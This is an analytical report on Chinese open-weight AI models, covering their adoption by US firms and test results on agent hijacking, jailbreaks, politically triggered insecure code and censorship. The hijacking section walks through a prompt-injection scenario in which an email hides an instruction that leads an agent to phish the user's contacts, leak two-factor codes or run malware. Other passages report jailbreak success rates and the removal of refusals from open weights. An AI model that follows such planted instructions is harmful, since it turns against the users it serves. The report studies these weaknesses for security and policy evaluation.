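*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found that Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million. The study also counted derivatives, the adapted versions that people upload to Hugging Face. Qwen's share reached 69% by February 2026, while Llama's had fallen to 11%. Publishing a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are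 building on Qwen, though the count misses versions that companies keep private.

DeepSeek leads only among models with more than 250 billion parameters, where it has 47% of the downloads the study tracked. None of CAISI's six known assessments is of a Qwen model. This makes sense if the aim is to find the most capable Chinese model, but it leaves out the family that Americans may be most likely to encounter.

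Scientific papers provide a measure of use that does not depend on downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 papers relying on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of that use, or about 27% of these papers, and Qwen alone appeared in 22%. The share in business could be quite different, because researchers have special reasons to choose open weights, such as being able to inspect and retrain the model.

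The most detailed evidence on American companies comes from the House investigation, which obtained documents and briefings from Anysphere, the rental site Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. Besides the origin of Composer 2, Bot Mutiny summarised what the committees found about the other two companies:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
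- DoorDash said that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. This is better evidence of real use than any download count because it shows that companies use Chinese models in everyday work for large numbers of American customers. At the $5,000 threshold, DoorDash's 25 families could account for as little as $125,000 of spending in all, a small amount for a company of its size.

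The committees chose these companies as examples, so their experience cannot show what share of American firms use Chinese models. Sales records would not show it either, since Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, but that figure covers users worldwide and has the usual problems of download counts.

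Using a model often is also different from depending on it. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately. The six-month estimate gives some support to the committees' comparison with Huawei's network equipment, though for most of DoorDash's uses, switching models would be far easier than replacing hardware.

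## Testing for security weaknesses: hijacked agents and bypassed refusals

When Airbnb runs a Qwen model on American servers, Alibaba does not see Airbnb customers' messages. But Airbnb still depends on how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, because that behaviour is built into the weights.

CAISI has tested both how well models resist hijacking and whether they refuse harmful requests. A company that installs an email assistant has good reason to keep any resistance to hijacking the model has, because it protects the company. Refusals protect other people from the user, so a user who is planning a crime will try to bypass them.

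### How a hijacking test works

Agents can be hijacked because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments the office published in January 2025, before it was renamed. The experiments used AgentDojo, a free testing program from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that places an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace.

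Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one from an attacker. One of the malicious tasks CAISI added was phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or reveal a password. A scenario of this kind could run as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise the morning's emails.
2. The agent opens the inbox. Hidden in one message is an instruction to find everyone the user is meeting that day and send each of them a link to some "meeting notes".
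3. A secure agent treats the instruction as part of the email and writes the summary. A hijacked agent opens the calendar and sends the attacker's link to each person by name.
4. If the agent completed the attacker's task, the run counts as a successful hijacking, even if the agent also wrote the summary.

The attack success rate, the percentage of scenarios that end in a hijacking, depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's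 software.

Attackers can also succeed more often by repeating an attack. On five malicious tasks, CAISI found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so the model must have consistently resisted some of the attacks.

An average can hide how serious the successful attacks are. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It stole files much less often, but a single theft could do great harm.

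### The 2025 result

In September 2025, NIST announced that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The ratio would be 12 if attackers hijacked 12% of DeepSeek agents and 1% of American ones, but also if they hijacked 96% and 8%. The average American rate must have been 8.3% or lower, since R1-0528's could not exceed 100%. News reports on the full assessment gave rates for some individual tasks, although for DeepSeek's other two models:

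- R1 tried to send the user's two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong.
- V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, and the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review.

These differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing a model, but the American models' 4% rate is not safe either. If the rates carried over to real companies, an attacker who sent the same trap to 1,000 companies would get login codes from about 40 if they all used the American models, and from about 370 if they all used R1.

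A public competition showed that customers of American companies also need to guard against agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Participants hijacked every model at least once. Attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

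Attacks that worked on the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones, but the reverse was not true. Someone who finds a way to hijack a well-defended model may therefore be able to hijack many others the same way.

### HijackEval and GLM-5.2

By July 2026, CAISI had built a private benchmark called HijackEval. In it, an agent works with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, any of which can contain an attack. CAISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2.

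For one, it collected 31 attacks that anyone could find online. It combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions (an email, a calendar event or a document), giving 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of the 31 attacks, then measured that attack's success on a separate set.

Using separate scenarios prevents luck from inflating the result. Suppose all 31 attacks really work 10% of the time and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. There is about a 75% chance that at least one will succeed five or more times and so appear to work at least 25% of the time. On new scenarios, its success rate would fall to around 10%.

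GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test, which is a good result but weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. Z.ai could have trained the model on attacks that were already public, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also looked fairly secure until CAISI and UK AISI wrote attacks specifically for it. A result of zero also does not prove that the true rate is zero, as with Kimi K3's failure to complete any browser attack.

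CAISI's other test used an automated system that tailored attacks to each model by repeatedly trying one and searching for a better one. CAISI recorded how the success rate of the best attack found so far rose with the number tried. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attacks than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed-weight American models.

This is closer to what a serious attacker would do, but CAISI ran it on only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five searches per model. CAISI therefore said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The American models also had their providers' filters switched on, which may partly explain their better results.

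Attacks that take many attempts are also easier to carry out against an open-weight model, because an attacker can download it and practise privately for as long as they like. With a closed-weight model, the attacker has to send each attempt to the provider, which may notice and close the account.

The size of any improvement in Chinese models between 2025 and 2026 is unclear, because CAISI has not published HijackEval results for the DeepSeek models it tested in 2025. But GLM-5.2's results show that not all Chinese models resist hijacking poorly.

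### Jailbreaks

R1-0528 also did badly on refusals in 2025. NIST said that when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong reported about the same gap, with ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The 94% figure is just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, perhaps because Ticong was reporting on particular types of request.

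According to MeriTalk, CAISI cautioned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The 94% figure is limited because it comes from a single jailbreaking technique. Another technique might have worked better on the American models, but it could not have raised DeepSeek's figure much.

Three outside tests also found that jailbreaks usually worked on Chinese models. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 within two weeks of its release. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose safeguards CAISI had left out of its May 2026 assessment. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which CAISI assessed only for cyber capability.

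| Model | Tester | Attacks used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | 50 common jailbreak prompts | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | One common technique | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | FAR.AI | Three strategies | 98–100% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Simple techniques in simulated tests | 64–100% |

The testers used different requests and attacks, so readers cannot use the percentages to rank the models. But the percentages make it unlikely that CAISI got its 2025 result by choosing an unusually damaging test.

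FAR.AI's result also helps answer the objection that CAISI's tests leave out any filters in the Chinese developers' own services. FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API, and any filters there stopped almost nothing. Jailbreaking also reduced the model's performance in biology, chemistry and coding only slightly.

Anthropic's study is limited because Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, chose the attacks. The same attacks all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but Anthropic builds those safeguards and knows better than anyone which attacks they stop. The study is therefore more convincing as evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak than as a measure of exactly how they compare with Claude's. Anthropic published its results about a month after Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai had spent two extra weeks on safety work before the release, but this evidently did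 not stop simple attacks.

### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help with

For GLM-5.2, CAISI tested refusals in more detail. Its findings on cyberattacks depended on how the request was worded.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with tasks such as planning an attack, building malicious software and avoiding security tools. It gave each request an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security professionals have legitimate reasons to ask about many of the same things. It tested each model with the plain requests, then again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. AI graders judged whether the model had fully complied. CAISI separately measured how many relevant details the answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

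GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. This contrasts clearly with the 2025 result for DeepSeek, although CAISI used different tests. With only 30 requests, each one changes the score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten of ExploitBench's browser-attack tasks and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused.

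The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds more to signs of bad intent in the request than to what the work could be used for. If so, a criminal could get its help without a jailbreak by leaving out the purpose. This could also explain why Anthropic easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards when public jailbreaks had done little against GLM-5.2, though the newer model may just be easier to jailbreak.

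It is harder to say whether GLM-5.2 should have refused. Defenders also build attacks to test how dangerous a flaw is and whether a fix works, and a model that always refused would be less useful to them. An American provider can block such requests from most people and give approved security teams wider access. Z.ai cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights, so it has to choose one level of caution for everyone.

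Ten tasks is also a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time. The test is good evidence that GLM-5.2 usually helps with this kind of work, but not that it always does.

UK AISI and CAISI found similar results for Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks on browser flaws or break into a simulated company network. The network test is more worrying because the model was carrying out an entire intrusion. But professional testers also break into networks with the owners' permission, and the institutes did not report whether K3 would have refused a request with an openly criminal purpose. They also did not compare K3's safeguards with those of American models, because they had switched off the American models' filters to measure capability.

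#### Biology

GLM-5.2 was less cautious about biology. CAISI asked it sensitive questions from another private benchmark, and it answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. It still answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. As with the cyber questions, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave a long, confident and wrong answer would have scored as less safe than one that gave a short, accurate hint. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker refusals than American models in biology, but not how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon.

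The American models' filters were on for this test too, including any their providers had designed for biology, and they may account for part of the difference.

### Removing refusals

All these results concern models with their trained refusals intact, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those.

This makes refusal tests a poor guide to what a well-equipped criminal group or a foreign government could do with an open-weight model. For them, the model's capability matters much more than whether it refuses. The tests are more useful for predicting what people can do through a hosted service or a company's chatbot, where they cannot change the weights. They also matter for people who lack the skill or computing power to change the model, although someone else can remove the refusals and share the altered version.

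A user can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss just as they can from GLM-5.2, so gpt-oss would be a fairer comparison than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

CAISI could have made that comparison in 2025, since gpt-oss was one of its four American reference models. But NIST's announcement gave only combined figures for the American models on hijacking and jailbreaks. For hijacking, the announcement used the term "frontier" models, which may or may not include gpt-oss.

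If the 8% jailbreak figure was an average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most roughly 32% of the requests, about a third of R1-0528's rate. It would have reached that maximum only if the other three models refused every request. If the 8% is such an average, publishing the weights does not fully explain DeepSeek's weak refusals, because an American company also published the weights of gpt-oss, which was much harder to jailbreak.

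The American models that CAISI listed for its security and safeguard tests in 2026 (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5) are all closed-weight, so the tests did not compare Chinese models with American open-weight ones. When CAISI described GLM-5.2 as probably more secure than other open-weight models, it was comparing GLM-5.2 with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Open weights also let others make a model safer. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. A company using a Chinese model can do similar work or add its own filters. But this costs money, and companies often choose these models because they are cheap.

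CAISI's hijacking results are a better guide than its jailbreak results to how an open-weight model will behave in practice, because users have no reason to remove a model's resistance to hijacking.

### Weakness or sabotage

CAISI's published results on hijacking and jailbreaks are evidence of poor security, but they do not show that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai weakened their models on purpose or built in a backdoor. A government that wanted to sabotage foreign companies would have little use for a weakness that any criminal could exploit, including against the many Chinese companies that use the same models. It would get more from a backdoor that only it knew how to trigger.

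The outside study that comes closest to looking for one is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave R1 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of whom the code was for, for example from a bank to a bank based in Tibet. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 responses. It used a downloaded copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

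Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs R1 wrote when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% based on the published figures, or about eight percentage points.

The model wrote 250 programs for each description, so the difference is between roughly 48 flawed programs and 68. If the programs are treated as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions besides the plain one, so three or four would be expected to differ this much in either direction even if none had any effect. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. The broader pattern is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code with several subjects that are sensitive in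 China, including the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

An AI judge rated the security of the code. It agreed with a human expert about whether the code was vulnerable for 91% of 85 sampled programs. A 9% error rate is about as large as the effect CrowdStrike was measuring, but the errors would mostly cancel out if the judge made them equally often for every description.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but R1 never added a real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' private data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The websites R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

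The effect on refusals was much larger than the effect on code. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". The name suggests something like a backdoor, though a refusal is visible to users, who can switch to another model. Insecure code is more dangerous because users may not notice it.

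CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to comply might have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which might then make its work worse whenever one of those groups came up. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training process, so this explanation remains a guess.

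The results also fit an accident better than deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would want the trigger to produce the flaw reliably, but nearly three-quarters of the programs for the control system in Tibet had no serious flaw, and R1 often wrote insecure code with no trigger at all. A deliberately subtle backdoor might produce similar results, so they don't rule one out. CrowdStrike could also find only the triggers it had thought to include.

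Whether DeepSeek intended the flaw makes little difference to a customer in Tibet with an insecure website. It matters more to a government deciding how to respond, because better training or outside testing may fix an accidental flaw, while deliberate sabotage would be a reason to avoid the developer altogether.

Companies can also get the weakness without using R1 itself. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, and they were often more extreme. A buyer who sees "Llama" in a model's name might not think to check for these biases.

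## Testing for political censorship

CrowdStrike suspected that R1 wrote insecure code as a side effect of being trained to follow the Chinese government's line. For its September 2025 report, CAISI tested directly whether DeepSeek's models followed that line by asking them about politically sensitive subjects and checking how often their answers repeated claims the Chinese Communist Party makes. In November it gave Kimi K2 Thinking a longer version of the test and published the results in December.

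### How CAISI scored the answers

The September test had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The models answered in their own words, in English and in Chinese.

CAISI reports the result as a CCP alignment score. Each answer a model gives is judged against a list of party talking points for that question, and the score is the average percentage of talking points that the answers agree with.

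A low average score can include a few answers that closely follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. For example, the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Chinese about the "reeducation camps" in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The chatbot called them vocational training centres that kept the region stable and said that all ethnic groups widely supported them. Suppose the list for this question had four talking points, including these two. The answer would score 50%. If the model then answered three other questions without agreeing with any talking points, its average would be 12.5%.

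The State Department may have helped CAISI build this test. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story from July 2025, described a memo on joint work by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials were asking Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They recorded whether each model engaged with the question and, if it did, how closely the answer matched Beijing's position. This method closely resembles CAISI's test, but the story does not mention CAISI, so the link is only a guess.

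It is also hard to tell how reliable the grading was, because neither NIST's announcement nor the Kimi report states how often two graders agreed on an answer. The American models scored only 2 to 3% in September, so the graders can't have been finding party propaganda everywhere. But those scores don't show how much propaganda the graders missed in the Chinese models' answers.

### Refusing, omitting and asserting

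A model can keep a user from learning about a sensitive subject by refusing to answer, leaving out important facts, or stating the official version as true. CAISI's score mainly measures the last. Under its definition, a model that deflected every question would agree with no talking points and score zero, as would one that answered every question fully and accurately. CAISI nevertheless labels its chart as a measure of censorship, with higher scores meaning more censorship.

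Chinese models differ in how they avoid a subject. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. Qwen answered every question but used party propaganda in 94% of its answers. DeepSeek used it in 78% and made factual errors in 34%. GLM-Z1, an earlier model from Z.ai, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English but refused in Chinese to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. Its Chinese refusals would have lowered its CCP alignment score.

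A tester who counted only refusals would miss much of the censorship in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that when four Chinese models would not comply with a request in English, they usually refused outright. In Chinese, they more often changed the subject or gave only part of the help requested.

Some answers leave out the requested information and make a political claim instead. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked in English for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from DeepSeek and Z.ai named none and replied that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve traditional culture. CAISI's method would catch this answer only if that claim was on its list, and would not penalise the model further for failing to name a programme.

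The State and Commerce officials' approach was better in this respect because they scored engagement separately from agreement. Readers could therefore distinguish a model that gave frank answers from one that didn't answer.

### The 2025 results

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

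The fourfold difference therefore fits V3.1's Chinese answers much better than its English ones, where its rate was only about twice the American rate. But NIST's figure covers DeepSeek's models in general, and R1-0528 was more censored than V3.1.

If each of the 190 questions produced one answer, V3.1 repeated a misleading talking point about 10 times in English and 23 times in Chinese, compared with 4 to 6 times for the American models. The September test is good evidence that V3.1 favours the party's version of events in Chinese, because chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 17 or more answers. It is weak evidence that V3.1 does so in English, where chance could easily explain the difference of about five.

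According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and with 7% in English. It agreed with very few in Spanish and Arabic, the two languages CAISI had added. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI had expanded the questions and the list of talking points since September, and it warned that scores from the two reports were not directly comparable. The new questions may have been more likely to draw out propaganda, so the Chinese-language scores of 26% for Kimi and 12% for V3.1 do not show that Kimi was twice as censored. Kimi's score can be compared with R1-0528's because CAISI ran both models on the expanded set.

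The memo that Reuters saw said each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship. CAISI's results support this only in part. R1-0528, from May 2025, was more censored than the original R1 from January. But V3.1, released three months later, was less censored, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, was only as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese.

#### The difference between languages

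Other researchers also found more censorship in Chinese than in English. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), measured how often models inserted Chinese Communist Party framing into answers about other countries.

| Source | Models | What the testers counted | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticong, on CAISI's September test | DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers that repeat misleading party talking points | 5% | 12% |
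| CAISI, December | Kimi K2 Thinking | Party talking points the model agrees with | 7% | 26% |
| *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* | Four Chinese models | Political answers that deflect or help only in part | 2% | 23% |
| CEIAS | Chinese models, including Kimi and DeepSeek | Answers with significant party framing, on the top ten topics | 24% | 59% |

The rows measure different things, so the table can't show which model is worst. But the rate in Chinese is at least twice the rate in English in every row.

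*Controlling information in the age of AI* reached the opposite conclusion. Its testers gave DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. One reason may be that they counted refusals as well as propaganda. They also tested the companies' chatbots, which may have filters that work in every language, whereas CAISI ran the models on its own servers. If so, CAISI's low English scores apply to downloaded models and understate the censorship in Chinese apps.

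### Rules, training data and filters

When DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot in English about the Xinjiang camps, the model wrote a 677-word answer that mentioned mass detention, torture and international condemnation. Two seconds later, a filter separate from the model replaced the answer with a suggestion to talk about something else.

Self-hosting removes this kind of filter. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) cited the technology writer Kevin Xu, who found that a local copy of DeepSeek's V3 would discuss Tiananmen and Xi Jinping. The article focused on subtler propaganda, which people miss when they ask only about the most obvious forbidden subjects.

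CAISI ran the DeepSeek models without filters, so filters can't explain its results. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) likewise studied "local censorship", meaning censorship that comes from R1 itself.

Some of the censorship in Chinese models probably came from the training data without anyone intending it. Chinese censors have removed much criticism of the government from the Chinese internet, and state media publish a great deal, so a model trained on Chinese text will learn the official version of many events. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Their developers had no duty to please the Chinese government, so the training data is the most likely cause.

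Chinese developers must comply with a rule on "core socialist values". The China Media Project found that a Chinese safety standard includes sample questions for testing whether models comply. The samples list efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity". This would explain why the models from DeepSeek and Z.ai responded to a harmless question about exchange programmes as if it were a trap.

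Chinese benchmarks also reward familiarity with party doctrine. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that covers Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and a compulsory university course on ideology and morals. A model could answer the questions correctly without endorsing the party, but a developer that wants a high score has a reason to include a lot of party material in training.

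The change between the two versions of R1 suggests deliberate training also plays a part. The original R1 explored sensitive questions at length and sometimes presented China's view as one among others. R1-0528, released four months later, usually gave a short template answer full of slogans, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). The Chinese internet did not change enough in four months to explain this. DeepSeek more likely changed how it trained the model, although nobody outside the company has shown what it did or whether officials asked for it.

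*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* provides further evidence of deliberate training. The Chinese models it tested refused by topic, so they refused a question about Tiananmen whether its wording was neutral or provocative. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording became more extreme, as an ordinary safeguard against harmful requests would. The models recognised the same political content but handled it very differently. The study concluded that models learn to recognise a sensitive subject separately from learning to choose a response to it.

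### Whether retraining removes the censorship

A censored model may still contain the facts it avoids. GLM-Z1 gave answers in English that it withheld in Chinese. In March 2025, a researcher at the Internet Governance Project got the original R1 to call Xi Jinping a dictator and describe forced labour in Xinjiang, without any advanced jailbreak. The project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025) presented this as evidence against the popular view of DeepSeek as a propaganda tool. The conversations show that R1 had learned a good deal that its developer would not have wanted it to repeat. They can't show how R1 usually answers, because they came from one person who was trying to get around the censorship.

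If a censored model still contains the facts, a company should be able to train it to state them. A study by the American company CTGT found that a new model can state them even when it learns from the censored one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash told researchers there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

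Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, found the opposite in *Guided Intelligence*. Its tests "consistently" showed that developers who built on Chinese models had trouble removing the official line. CrowdStrike's results for the Llama model trained on R1's answers also suggest this.

The disagreement may come from what the new training covered. If a developer distils a Chinese model's skill in mathematics and coding, the examples may contain no politics, and the new model will answer political questions from its other training. If the examples include the Chinese model's answers on many subjects, the new model is more likely to acquire the slant. A developer who retrains the Chinese model itself starts with the slant, and may then correct the answers about Tiananmen and Tibet but leave the bias on subjects the developer did not think to check.

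A company that adapts a Chinese model therefore has to test the finished product to find out whether it is still censored. CAISI's scores for the original model can't establish this.

### Should a government grade political answers?

A government that scores answers on political history is judging what is true in a dispute with a rival. The Trump administration called for these tests in its AI Action Plan, in a section on protecting "Free Speech and American Values". *China Chatbot 25*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, said the proposal had merit but acknowledged that talk of American values might make some readers uneasy.

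The objection is more serious for some talking points than for others. Witnesses, satellite images and leaked Chinese documents show that the camps in Xinjiang exist, so a model that denies them is wrong no matter who grades it. In the memo that Reuters saw, backing China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea also counted as alignment with Beijing. Who owns an island is partly a legal and political question, so although an answer that takes China's side is slanted, evaluators would need to argue that it is also inaccurate.

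CAISI's wording blurs this distinction. NIST called the narratives in the September test "inaccurate and misleading", while the December report refers only to "CCP talking points", some of which could be true. CAISI could fix much of this by separating factual claims from political positions and publishing its evidence that each factual claim is false.

Hartford complained that nobody could check CAISI's private benchmarks. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the questions, but CAISI could release a few dozen of them, with the models' answers and the grades, and keep the rest private. Readers could then judge whether the grading was fair. This would be more useful for political questions than for mathematics, where few people dispute the right answer.

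Universities, European institutes and Chinese-media specialists have found the same slant using their own questions, so the evidence does not come only from the American government. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) also looked for it by asking DeepSeek about Estonia, and found that the answers were more neutral the further back in history the questions went. Governments have their own interests in such results, but the Estonian service knows Estonia well, and China's censors have little reason to mention the country.

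#### The slants of American models

Hartford also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. CAISI put the same questions to models from both countries, but it scored the answers only for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. A model that repeated US government claims could therefore have got a perfect result.

CAISI can justify its choice of tests by pointing to its instructions, which are to look for malign foreign influence. But the tests don't show that American models are politically neutral. Reuters pointed out that slanted models were not just a Chinese problem, citing Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which had endorsed Hitler and attacked Jews after changes that Musk announced.

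A fairer test would include a matching list of misleading American claims, score every model against both lists, and grade the answers carefully. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in three language versions, after removing names, dates and places that might give away the subject. It found more Chinese propaganda in R1's answers. But GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the answers, and people checked only some of its decisions. The study also measured "anti-U.S. sentiment", which accurate criticism of American policy could easily increase.

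Hartford also argued that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views. The results for GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese support this. This explains the slant, but a student who relies on a false answer about Xinjiang is misinformed whether the cause was law or training data.

### How much it matters in practice

Most businesses would never notice a 5% rate on questions chosen for their political sensitivity. A programmer who uses Kimi to fix software, or a shop that uses Qwen to sort invoices, will rarely ask about Tiananmen, and the hijacking results matter far more to them.

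The risk is higher for products that answer open questions, such as search tools, tutoring services and news summaries, and higher still if customers write in Chinese. Many of those customers live in Taiwan, Singapore or the United States, outside the reach of China's censors.

CEIAS found that the problem extends beyond questions about China. When asked about human rights, political opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, some models switched from discussing that country to repeating China's official positions. Kimi did this in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. The country's location and relations with China made no difference. An aid organisation that asked for a summary of the treatment of minorities in Peru could get a paragraph of Chinese policy instead. Most readers would notice that, but they would be less likely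 to notice if the model left out part of the story.

CEIAS's 24% in English also makes Kimi's 7% in CAISI's test look less reassuring. The two figures come from different questions and counting methods, and CEIAS's covers several models. But they suggest that a test with only questions about China can miss some of the effect.

The evidence for harm to ordinary coding is weaker. In the headline example from CrowdStrike's study, mentioning a sensitive subject in the prompt raised DeepSeek's rate of insecure code by only about eight percentage points, and a company whose prompts never mention such subjects has no reason to expect that rise. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, described a dramatic decline in DeepSeek's coding and said the study had shown Chinese models acting on the party line as well as repeating it.

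### No published results since 2025

CAISI has published no censorship scores for any model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, although the Action Plan asked for such tests, and it is not known to have given a reason. The rapid growth of cyber abilities in spring 2026 probably changed its priorities, and UK AISI and CAISI had little time with Kimi K3. These reasons don't explain the omission for V4 Pro, which CAISI tested on high-school mathematics and abstract puzzles. Cost is also an unlikely reason, because CAISI was already running V4 Pro on its own servers, and a few hundred short answers would have used very little computing compared with PortBench's programming tasks. CAISI may have decided that the political results were less useful to the government than the others, or too easy to dispute, but this is speculation.

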